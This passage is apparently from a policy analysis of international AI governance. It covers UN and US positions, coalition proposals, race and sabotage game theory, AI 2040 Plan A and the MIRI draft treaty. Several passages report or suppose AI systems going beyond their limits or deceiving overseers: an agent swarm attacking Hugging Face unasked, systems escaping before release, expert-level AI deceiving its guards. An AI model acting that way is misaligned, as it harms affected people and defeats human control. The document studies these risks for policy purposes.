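| Known power over frontier developers | None | None | None |

### American opposition at the UN

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 states did not vote. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

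US opposition extended beyond the panel. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". This position was a sharp change from 2024, when American diplomats brought AI to the General Assembly. It is consistent with the July 2025 Action Plan, which treats international bodies mainly as places to promote American values and resist Chinese influence.

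The American objection is weak as a description of the panel, which cannot prescribe anything. It makes more sense as a worry about what the UN bodies could become. If the General Assembly ever moved from reports to rules, the United States would have one vote in 193 on measures that mainly affected its companies. American officials kept Intelsat out of the UN in the 1960s partly for the same reason. Current American officials may also fear that authoritarian governments would use global AI rules to justify censorship.

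The Trump administration supports some international cooperation on AI. In his September 2025 speech to the General Assembly, the president said his government would lead an effort to use an AI verification system to help enforce the ban on biological weapons. The administration has also held direct talks with China on AI. It prefers arrangements that it leads or negotiates with a few governments, which leaves out most of the 118 countries the advisory body counted.

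### Effects on frontier developers

Neither WAICO nor the UN bodies have required a frontier developer to test, delay or withdraw a model. Individual governments have done more. In June 2026, the US government, acting alone and citing its own security, suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. Since 2023, Chinese law has required Chinese developers to pass security assessments before they offer many AI services to the public.

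Adding members would not change this by itself. Keeping dangerous AI contained is a weakest-link good, so the members that matter most are those whose companies could build it. A 39th signature from a country without a frontier laboratory would make WAICO more representative but would not restrain any of those companies. The UN has the opposite problem, because all the leading AI states belong to it but none has given it authority over AI developers.

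Universal wording still has a limited use. China has repeatedly endorsed human control of AI in public, and other governments can quote those statements if it later resists safety rules. Breaking such a promise might embarrass China, but the promise is too vague for anyone to tell when a company has broken it. A commitment to human control would need to specify, for instance, which tests a model must pass before release and who may see the results.

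These institutions could still impose restraints in the future. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 with little authority and became the inspector for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty more than a decade later, after the nuclear powers had agreed on it. The UN panel could similarly serve a future AI agreement by giving rivals an account of the risks that neither of them wrote. WAICO is less likely to have that role while its voting rules remain unpublished and the United States stays out.

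China could use WAICO to restrain AI development without American consent. It could publish the agreement and let other members help decide how to test Chinese frontier models before release. That would slow Chinese companies somewhat and require them to disclose more, and it would not bind American laboratories. But it would give the other members a say in how a frontier developer behaves, which neither WAICO's published aims nor the American offer of AI exports gives them.

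## A coalition of democracies with a lead over China

Several writers have proposed a coalition of democracies as a middle option between American dominance and an organisation open to every state. Its members would stay ahead of China in AI, slow the spread of dangerous systems, and share the benefits of AI with countries that accept their terms. The writers argue that this would make democracies more secure and everyone safer. The United States would have most of the control, and its allies would play supporting roles.

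### From a government project to a slower frontier

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed the most centralised version in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AI could plausibly match human AI researchers by 2027, and that many copies working together could then produce superintelligence within about a year. He expected the US government to take charge before that happened, as it had with the atomic bomb. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and cloud companies and AI laboratories would work with the government. Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democracies would join as close allies. A wider group of states, including dictatorships, would get peaceful uses of superintelligence and a promise that the alliance would not attack them with it. In exchange, they would give up their own superintelligence projects. China would also receive an offer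 once it could see that it was going to lose.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a looser arrangement, which he called an "entente", that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Tegmark (2024) quotes the main passage in *The Hopium Wars* to attack it. Under Amodei's plan, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority ("the stick") and offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries that supported it ("the carrot"). Its worst adversaries would end up isolated, and would be better off if they stopped competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union fell.

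He later wrote more about the dangers posed by democracies and AI companies. In a January 2026 essay, he wanted democracies to use AI only in ways that did not make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He also named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that these companies train the models, control large data centres and can influence huge numbers of users.

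A bigger change followed on 12 September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow down the improvement of AI models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, a target nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. His plan had three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

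1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because it is legally difficult for competitors to coordinate.
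3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The 2024 coalition was meant to scale up quickly and isolate its adversaries, while the 2026 version would slow down and try to reach an understanding with them. Amodei still wanted chip controls and an American lead, but now the lead would provide time for safety work. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reports Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If that lead were seven months, American companies could spend up to seven months on extra safety work.

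On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for legislation. Developers would assess risks before training an advanced model, and the government could block models that failed independent tests. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* (2026). Amodei still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. He announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

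### Plans that give allies a larger part

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, gives more attention to the rules that members would follow. He draws on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, in which the United States, then the leader in nuclear technology, promised to promote its peaceful uses and reduce its dangers. He wants the United States and its democratic allies to do the same with AI. Members would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries that would otherwise get little. They would also use controls on chips and cloud computing to stop outsiders from undercutting these commitments.

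The plan's duty to regulate at home would restrain the leading state too, so the plan would do more than control supply to others. It is modeled on nuclear cooperation, which has not always prevented misuse. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used American heavy water. A coalition that shares AI through the cloud could cut off a member that misused it, but honest members would also depend on access that could be withdrawn.

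*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes combining four institutions. States would regulate training runs that use more than a certain amount of computing power. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national rules, and promote research and benefit-sharing. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, states without rules certified by the agency could not import advanced chips. The United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs together at highly secure sites. Belfield argues that this partnership could be safer, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than projects run by one state or by large technology companies alone.

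The partnership would begin with a pilot project, grow if the pilot succeeded, and absorb the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. This order is practical for the founders, but a country such as China would be negotiating with an established group that already held the largest computers.

Belfield relies on chips because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while the dual-use nuclear goods he compares them with each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. He concedes that his plan would be much less appealing if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made large data centres less important. Threatening to withhold chips would also work poorly against the United States, because its companies design the most advanced chips and the agreement would build on its export controls.

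| Proposal | Who would run frontier AI | What other states would get | What they would accept in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A US government project with companies and close allies | Peaceful uses and a promise of no attack | No superintelligence projects of their own |
| Amodei's entente, 2024 | Companies in a coalition of democracies | Benefits of powerful AI | Support for the coalition's strategy |
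| Chips for Peace, 2024 | Companies that member states regulate | A share of the benefits | Domestic rules and controls on trade with outsiders |
| Belfield's partnership, 2024 | The United States, allies and companies jointly | Advanced chips and a share of the benefits | Rules certified by an international agency |
| Amodei's pacing plan, 2026 | Existing companies, with outside evaluators inside them | Lower risk from a slower frontier | Verified limits, if their companies build frontier AI |

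Aschenbrenner's plan and the one in Amodei's 2024 essay would require the most of other states and specify the least restraint on the leader. O'Keefe's and Belfield's plans would bind the coalition's own members as well, which makes them closer to shared frameworks, although a founding group of American allies would still write the first rules. The Intelsat model went further in one respect because it included a fixed date for renegotiation.

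### The argument in steps

Despite their differences, these proposals depend on roughly the same chain of reasoning:

1. AI will soon be powerful enough for whoever leads in it to gain a decisive military and economic advantage.
2. The United States cannot remove this danger by stopping, because China would continue.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse for the world than a democratic one.
4. Democracies can keep their lead because they and their allies control the supply of advanced chips.
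5. A leader with time in hand can test its systems, and delay them if necessary, without being overtaken.
6. The benefits of AI will persuade other states to join, and the last rivals will eventually find it better to accept the same bargain.

Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, but he questions whether a lead would bring domination. He asks what the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how long it would last. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots in its factories. Military drones also need minerals, energy, trained engineers and supply lines, none of which a better model provides by itself. This objection weakens the case for racing over small differences between models. It has less force if AI soon does the work of engineers and military planners, as Amodei and Aschenbrenner expect.

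Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's reasoning, because Amodei fears that AI will escape human control but assumes that China's AI would obey the Chinese government. The passage Bauschard quotes partly resolves this. In it, Amodei expects Chinese projects to run alignment risks, meaning the danger that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, but adds that "even if they avoid those risks" they could dominate democracies militarily. He can consistently fear both outcomes because either would be bad for democracies.

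The weaker claim in that passage is that American companies are "carefully preventing" such risks. An American company's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and Amodei himself writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Chinese developers may be less careful, but arguing that the whole world should prefer American leadership on safety grounds requires evidence that they are.

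Commercial interest is another reason for caution. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies have used the fear of China to argue for military contracts, looser regulation and export controls. It also argues that the idea of a race may be wrong about what China is trying to do with AI. Anthropic would gain if chip controls held back its Chinese competitors. But the evaluators and delays that Amodei proposes would burden Anthropic, so self-interest does not explain his whole plan.

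### The answers from Beijing and Washington

Chinese officials rejected the September essay within two days. Asked about it on 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve "no one's interest", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions to contain China. A senior security official had just published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere.

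These replies criticized the attempt to preserve an American lead. As KPBS reports them, none objected to safety tests or outside evaluators, and none offered to slow Chinese development. China could support a slower pace and still refuse this plan, because the plan asks it to help with safety while it remains short of chips. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore want the United States to bargain with its power to hold back Chinese AI, threatening to use it unless both sides slow down.

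The United States can use chip controls as a bargaining tool only if it is willing to relax them when China agrees to mutual limits. If the coalition means the controls to keep democracies ahead permanently, the United States has nothing to offer China in return. The Soviet Union faced a similar problem with the Baruch Plan.

President Trump rejected the plan for the opposite reason. On the same day as the Foreign Ministry's answer, he called the push to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) also quotes his view that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei's second step needs government support, so Trump's opposition was a serious obstacle. The leaders of OpenAI and xAI had also called for a slower pace, but companies can drop such voluntary positions when a competitor moves ahead.

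### How much time a lead buys

The case for a careful leader depends on the size of its lead. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, in February 2025 that if the United States and China were even, nothing would stop either from pressing ahead with AI. Anthropic has since published two scenarios for 2028. In the favourable one, democracies secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which the company thinks would also help them talk to Chinese experts about safety.

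The present lead is smaller. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind. On that estimate, Anthropic's six-week delay would have used up about a fifth of the American lead if every American company had also delayed.

China's pace, however, depends partly on America's, because Chinese laboratories save time by following closely behind the leader. They train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), adopt techniques that others have already shown to work, and sometimes benefit from leaked secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice the present gap. If American companies slow down, Chinese laboratories will also have less to copy.

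The article applies this reasoning to two kinds of slowdown. If the government limited American companies' computing power or their use of AI to automate research, they would lose part of their lead but probably not all of it. Each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power, so losing a large share of that power slows progress less than one might expect. If companies instead built models at full speed but delayed releasing them for safety tests, the real gap might stay the same or even grow. Suppose China gains six months by following American companies closely. Delaying every American release by six months would remove roughly all of that gain.

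If these estimates are right, Amodei's limit is too strict, and the United States could regulate its companies without waiting for Chinese consent, making step 2 of the argument less of an obstacle to safety rules. But the estimates depend on how quickly China could develop its own methods with fewer American ones to follow, which nobody has observed. Delaying releases also does nothing about systems that escape before release. According to Goldstein and Salib, the incidents that prompted the calls for a slowdown involved unreleased models.

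### A game with two racers

A simple game shows why two states might race even when both would prefer not to. Suppose Arland and Borland each choose either to race, building the most capable AI as fast as possible, or to hold, leaving time for safety. The first number in each cell is Arland's payoff, and the second is Borland's.

| | Borland holds | Borland races |
|---|---|---|
| **Arland holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
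| **Arland races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Borland holds, Arland gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding. If Borland races, Arland gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding. Racing is better either way, and Borland faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by holding. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Blomquist and colleagues described.

Now suppose that any race, by one state or both, brings a chance *p* of a disaster that costs each of them 10. Arland's expected payoffs become:

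| Arland's choice | If Borland holds | If Borland races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 3 | −10*p* |
| Race | 4 − 10*p* | 1 − 10*p* |

Holding is now the best reply to holding if 3 is greater than 4 − 10*p*, which means *p* is above 0.1. Racing is still the best reply to racing, because the disaster may happen either way and the racer gets the extra point. Above the threshold, the game has two stable outcomes, one in which both sides hold and one in which both race.

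The choice between them depends on trust. If Arland believes that Borland will hold with probability *h*, holding is the better choice only when *h* exceeds 1/(10*p*). With a 20 per cent chance of disaster, Arland must think it more likely than not that Borland will hold. With a 50 per cent chance, a probability above one in five is enough. Better information about a rival can therefore stop a race even if neither state's goals change. A race can also start because the two governments disagree about the danger. A government that puts *p* at 5 per cent will race, and its rival will then race too, even if it thinks disaster is much more likely.

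The entente strategy proposed in 2024 aimed for an outcome in which democracies race and China cannot. That outcome is best for the democracies when *p* is small, but worse for them than mutual restraint once *p* exceeds 0.1.

### The danger of losing control

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, thinks the chance of disaster is far above any such threshold. He distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both lose massively if either crosses the finish line. He calls the race to AGI a suicide race because he expects AI companies to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. He argues that most alignment work has trained models not to say bad things, which is different from making them not want bad things.

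He also thinks that if the West pursues the entente, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners on safety. This changes the game's payoffs if a second racer makes disaster more likely. Suppose one racer creates a 20 per cent chance of disaster and two create a 35 per cent chance. If Borland is already racing, Arland expects −2 from holding and −2.5 from racing, so it should hold. Holding is the best reply to racing whenever the second racer adds more than 10 percentage points to the risk.

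Supporters of a lead can answer that it is meant to prevent this situation, because a state that is well ahead doesn't need to cut corners. This works only if the leader uses its margin to slow down. In 2024 Amodei asked the coalition to scale quickly but didn't make clear when, if ever, it would slow down. His September essay conceded much of Tegmark's point about speed, although he still thinks developers can build AI safely if they take enough care.

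A second reply is that authoritarian rule, like loss of control, could be permanent. One reader of Tegmark's essay suggested that the disagreement depends on which is more dangerous. Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship more may accept a considerable risk of disaster to keep a dictatorship from taking the lead. This trade makes little sense under Tegmark's reasoning, because nobody rules after losing control of a superintelligent system, democratically or otherwise.

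Tegmark proposes that governments promote "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that help with specific tasks such as medical research or driving. Developers of AGI would have to meet quantitative safety standards first, as makers of drugs, aircraft and reactors do. He cites a limit on the risk of nuclear meltdown of below 0.0001 per cent per year. The 10 per cent risk at which holding becomes attractive in the game is 100,000 times higher. Two rivals may accept that much danger when they compare only their own gains and losses.

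His alternative also has a national framing. The United States and China would each adopt safety standards "purely out of national self-interest", as states do for medicines. They would then have a reason to harmonise their rules and to jointly pressure other countries, so that unsafe developers could not move abroad. This plan could restrain both leaders, which the entente does not require. Smaller countries would be safer if it worked, but they would still follow rules made by two powers. The plan also assumes that Washington and Beijing will both see the danger, because a state that does not will have no self-interested reason to hold back its companies.

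### Sabotage as a deterrent

In the game so far, a state has no way to stop a rival. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, add one in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), arguing that if one state bids for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the attempt. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Two months earlier, Wang had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer.

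MAIM is based on how a state would respond to a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. If the rival succeeds and controls it, the state may never be safe again. If the rival loses control of it, the state suffers along with everyone else. Either prospect gives the state a reason to act before the project succeeds. It could spy on the project, secretly corrupt a training run, attack the power supply or, at the extreme, bomb the data centres. Large data centres are hard to hide and easier to damage than to build. A government that understands this should not rush for dominance, because it should expect to fail. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore oppose a crash programme like Aschenbrenner's, although they support chip controls and want the United States to stay competitive.

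If *p* is again zero in the game, and sabotage works with probability *s* and leaves a lone racer with 0 when it does, racing alone is worth 4(1 − *s*). This is less than the 3 from holding when *s* is greater than one quarter. The threat of fairly unreliable sabotage could therefore deter a race, even if neither state worried about losing control.

But *s* must include the chance of detection. If Borland has an even chance of noticing Arland's project in time, and a 40 per cent chance of stopping it after that, *s* is only 0.2, which is too low. Detection may be difficult. Satellites can show a data centre being built, but not whether the chips inside are training a commercial product or a system meant for domination, and these could be the same system. An important advance might also come from a better algorithm, which would change nothing outside the building. And nobody has agreed on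 how close to superintelligence a project must come before it counts as a bid for dominance. A state may set the line too late to stop a rival, or so early that it attacks over an ordinary product.

The risk of escalation may also make a threat of sabotage less believable, and so less of a deterrent. Suppose that sabotage has a chance *s* of restoring Borland's payoff to 3 and otherwise leaves it with 0, and that any attack carries a chance *w* of a war that costs each state 10. Borland gains from attacking only if 3*s* is greater than 10*w*. If the attack has an even chance of working, the risk of war must be below 15 per cent. A quiet cyberattack might meet that condition, but the victim could restore its model from a backup. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons would do more lasting damage but carry a much higher risk of war.

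Nuclear deterrence has an advantage over MAIM because a state retaliates after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a state must strike first, based on its judgement of what a rival is building and how soon the rival will finish. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states reduce the dangers by agreeing which responses would follow which steps, placing data centres away from cities, and letting rivals learn more about their projects. These measures require states to cooperate while threatening one another. The superpowers cooperated similarly during the Cold War, through hotlines and arms control, but only after they had come close to war over Cuba.

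MAIM poses a problem for the coalition even if sabotage is unreliable. A larger American lead allows more time for caution, but it may also make China more afraid that it is about to lose permanently. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, that warned China might then move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects. He writes that an overwhelming lead "could look like a closing window" from Beijing. A credible promise to limit what the leader does with its AI might reduce that fear, but China could rely on the promise only if it could check that the leader was keeping it.

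### States outside the race

The game leaves out about 190 countries. With a 5 per cent chance of disaster, racing is still the best choice for both Arland and Borland, whatever the other does. If both race, a third country that would also lose 10 in a disaster has an expected loss of 0.5, which it cannot change. It faces the same risk if only one of them races. A war over a sabotaged data centre would also hurt it, for example through lost trade and higher food prices.

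The coalition's offer to share benefits is a partial answer. In the game, an outsider gains overall if its share is worth more than 10*p*, or 0.5 when the risk is 5 per cent. But only the racers decide how much risk to take and how much to share. A government that thinks the true risk is 20 per cent would want benefits worth more than 2, and it cannot stop the race if the offer is smaller. Refusing would leave it with the same danger and no benefits, so accepting would not show that it approved of the race.

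Kumari asks whether the rest of the world can have a say if the United States and China set the pace. If those two slowed down, the risk would fall for everyone, including countries with no say in the decision. To influence how far they slow down, a country needs something they want. The Netherlands and Taiwan have their chip industries, but most countries have nothing comparable to withhold.

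## Draft agreements to slow down or halt superintelligence

A coalition of democracies would bargain with China from a position of strength. Two other proposals start with a deal between the United States and China that limits both. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from July 2026, would delay superintelligence by about ten years. A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released in November 2025 would halt work towards it, possibly for decades. Both proposals cite a danger to everyone, but address two governments and leave most decisions to them. A third proposal begins with middle powers, which are states with diplomatic or economic weight that do not lead in frontier AI.

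### Plan A step by step

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, described a race that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* recommends a path in which the American and Chinese governments act in time to delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

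Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, and *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describe roughly this sequence:

1. In the late 2020s, after several alarming advances in AI, a US president proposes joint regulation to China, which agrees.
2. Both countries declare their AI chips. The whole world stops training new models while negotiators work out lasting rules.
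3. In the early 2030s, companies resume training in monitored data centres, under a ceiling on capability that both governments raise at the same rate.
4. In the mid-2030s, progress pauses at AI systems about as capable as the best human experts. Vast numbers of them work on aligning AI with its makers' goals.
5. Around 2040, once researchers are certain that the systems are aligned, governments give them final control over matters such as nuclear launches, and work on superintelligence begins.

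The deal is meant to hold even if each side cheats as much as it can. By the proposal's estimate, the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, since large data centres are hard to hide and sales records lead to many of the other chips. Owners would move their chips to licensed sites that the other side could inspect. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. The 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, puts the cost of the initial equipment at less than $10 billion and the extra cost of each new data centre at 0.1 to 1 per cent.

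The authors calculate that if China hid the remaining 1.5 per cent of chips and used them to build a military AI, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected that China might cheat anyway, because the deal would slow the United States whether or not the secret project succeeded. But the deal would slow China too, since nearly all its chips would be under the same limits.

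The plan's main tool is "total research transparency". Companies would publish their training methods and experiments, so that other governments could see a dangerous practice and ask for a ban. Conversations with customers would stay private. Companies would also not release the weights of frontier models, because a secret project could build on them, and in the scenario's default course only two months separate expert-level AI from superintelligence. Anyone with the weights could also remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping to design a biological weapon.

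Ajeya Cotra, who works at the model-testing organisation METR, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that Plan A would give outside scientists more access than METR had when it studied the risks at several AI companies. METR had to justify each question in advance and let the companies redact their answers. Under Plan A, the scientists could run the same experiments as the companies' own researchers without possessing the models' weights, and could then point out a breach of even a vaguely worded rule.

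The last part of the design addresses what happens if the deal collapses. Computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, so a new race could start with 10 or 100 times as much as before. Under an arrangement called "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", each power would therefore build its new data centres where its rival could seize or destroy them. China's would go in Canada and America's in Mongolia, and the hosts would receive payments, jobs and a share in the AI economy. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, concedes that building so many data centres makes sense only if the destruction would work, verification is reliable, and faster progress brings large benefits.

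### A plan addressed to Washington

Cotra describes Plan A as a recommendation for how the United States should handle superintelligence. The American government in the story therefore makes only good decisions, while every other government is meant to act as it really would. This means Plan A has to explain why China would agree. It argues that China would also fear losing control, and that an enforced tie would suit the country that was behind.

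*AI 2040* did not have to explain why the United States, which would give up more, would agree. Cotra writes that research transparency would force the world's most powerful companies to destroy most of the value of their intellectual property, and would cost the country much of its lead over China. *AI 2040* also predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot assume the political change on which the policy depends.

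Friedman reports that Plan A's authors individually give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, while 80,000 Hours gives 5 to 20 per cent for Plan A "or something like it". The authors also estimate a chance of about 48 per cent that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If that estimate applies to any deal reached, the chance of a deal that is still sound after ten years is about 2 to 8 per cent. Kokotajlo defends the plan on the grounds that every alternative he knows is worse, even though he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent if governments adopt it.

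The arrangements for a collapse also protect the American position. Destroying the new data centres would roughly restore the earlier balance of computing power, in which the United States led. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 similarly aimed to keep the country relatively secure if international control failed. Plan A protects the United States less well, because China would keep everything it had learned from the published research.

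Between the two powers, however, the terms are fairly equal. American companies would train under the same ceiling as Chinese ones, Chinese inspectors would visit American data centres, and neither country would have to disarm first. The White House accepted far less restraint in its July 2025 plan. The American viewpoint has more effect on how the plan treats other countries. Astral Codex Ten remarks that including them "isn't strictly necessary", since they can do little with AI by themselves, but calls it a nice gesture. A plan written for a wider group of governments would have had to show why Brazil or India should accept it, as this one does for China.

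Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the first step, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match the rules. Because Chinese laboratories rely heavily on American advances, slowing the United States would slow China too. If he is right, an American president could start without Chinese consent, and would already have regulated American companies before asking China to open its data centres.

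### The MIRI draft treaty

MIRI, a research organisation in California, has warned about superintelligence for over two decades. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty to prevent this. It argues that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction, a figure it attributes to many experts, would justify a halt.

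They also explain why the treaty has to be global. If only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up with today's frontier in about six months. If China stopped too, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer may use to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
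|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer discloses its code and data, uses only approved methods, and waits for inspectors' written consent |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ to retrain a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

These limits are lower than current practice. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, three times the limit, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

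To enforce the limits, governments would have 120 days to bring every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals, but it would affect many universities and companies because its computing-power threshold is about one forty-seventh of that in the American data-centre rule of November 2026. Private owners could keep their chips but would need permission to move them.

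The figure of 16 is based on how long training takes. Sixteen H100s working at half their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would reach 10²² in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. A larger hidden group would be more dangerous, since 1,000 H100s running at the same speed would reach 10²⁴ in 12 days. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find 100,000 chips in one place and probably 10,000, but are unsure about 1,000. The limit includes a safety margin, because they expect models of that size to be harmless with present methods, but the margin shrinks as methods improve.

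The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI systems more capable, because better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to about a third of the previous year's amount each year. If this continued for four years, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 1.2 × 10²² (10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴), and 16 H100s could train it in nine days. Members would check on one another through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

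Plan A would have companies publish much of this research. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project announcement argued that publication could lead to a method so efficient that nobody would need a large data centre. He wanted to limit advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances and let American and Chinese officials watch each other's laboratories. Kokotajlo answered that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to stricter measures if governments had the will. Another reader pointed out that if a method were efficient enough, both governments could run superintelligence in secret.

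### A moving ceiling or a long halt

Both groups want to delay superintelligence until alignment is solved, but they disagree about how to use the time. The AI Futures Project considered a full stop, which it calls "Plan S", and thinks it might be the better choice. It mainly worries that treaties do not last. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow held for about thirty years, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran broke down much sooner. If a halt produced little progress on alignment and then collapsed, the world would return to the same race. Plan A would use expert-level AI to solve alignment sooner and keep those systems in guarded data centres in case they were untrustworthy.

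Scher and colleagues call relying on AI to solve alignment an irresponsible gamble, because early systems might be unable to solve it and more capable systems that could might also be dangerous. They want to stop before anyone trains such a system, because once one exists, governments would have to control its everyday use as well as further training. Their restrictions would end only after certain conditions were met, such as a record of solving alignment problems over several years.

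The choice depends on which failure is more likely: an agreement that collapses before researchers solve alignment, or an expert-level AI that deceives the people guarding it. The paper's own estimate of a 48 per cent chance of trouble within ten years counts against both plans, because Plan A would need to last until about 2040 and the MIRI treaty might need to last much longer.

One critic in the AI Futures Project discussion proposed making a halt easier to restore. Governments would destroy many existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make them, so that a new race would take 10 to 20 years to start. The project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. But a hidden stock of 100,000 chips, which would give a cheat little advantage under Plan A, might be decisive in a world with few other chips.

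### Brazil and India under a two-power agreement

A third state would give up different things under the two plans, but it would have little say in either.

| | Plan A | MIRI draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What it gives up | Training above the ceiling, secret AI research, and AI-driven growth outside monitored zones | Large training runs, research on more capable general AI, and larger groups of chips outside monitored sites |
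| What it receives | Access to the new AI systems, data centres on its territory and a share of AI wealth | Continued use of current AI and access to chips for permitted purposes |
| What it decides | How to regulate its own companies below the ceiling | How to enforce the limits at home |
| What happens if it stays out | Chip factories sell only to licensed customers | No access to AI chips, and possibly sanctions |

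Astral Codex Ten describes the other states in Plan A as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". The MIRI treaty's Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China. It could add members and invite other states to discussions. The Council would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the head of the technical body, and either founder could veto any decision. Scher and colleagues say the Council emulates the International Atomic Energy Agency's board, which oversees nuclear safeguards, but that board has 35 members.

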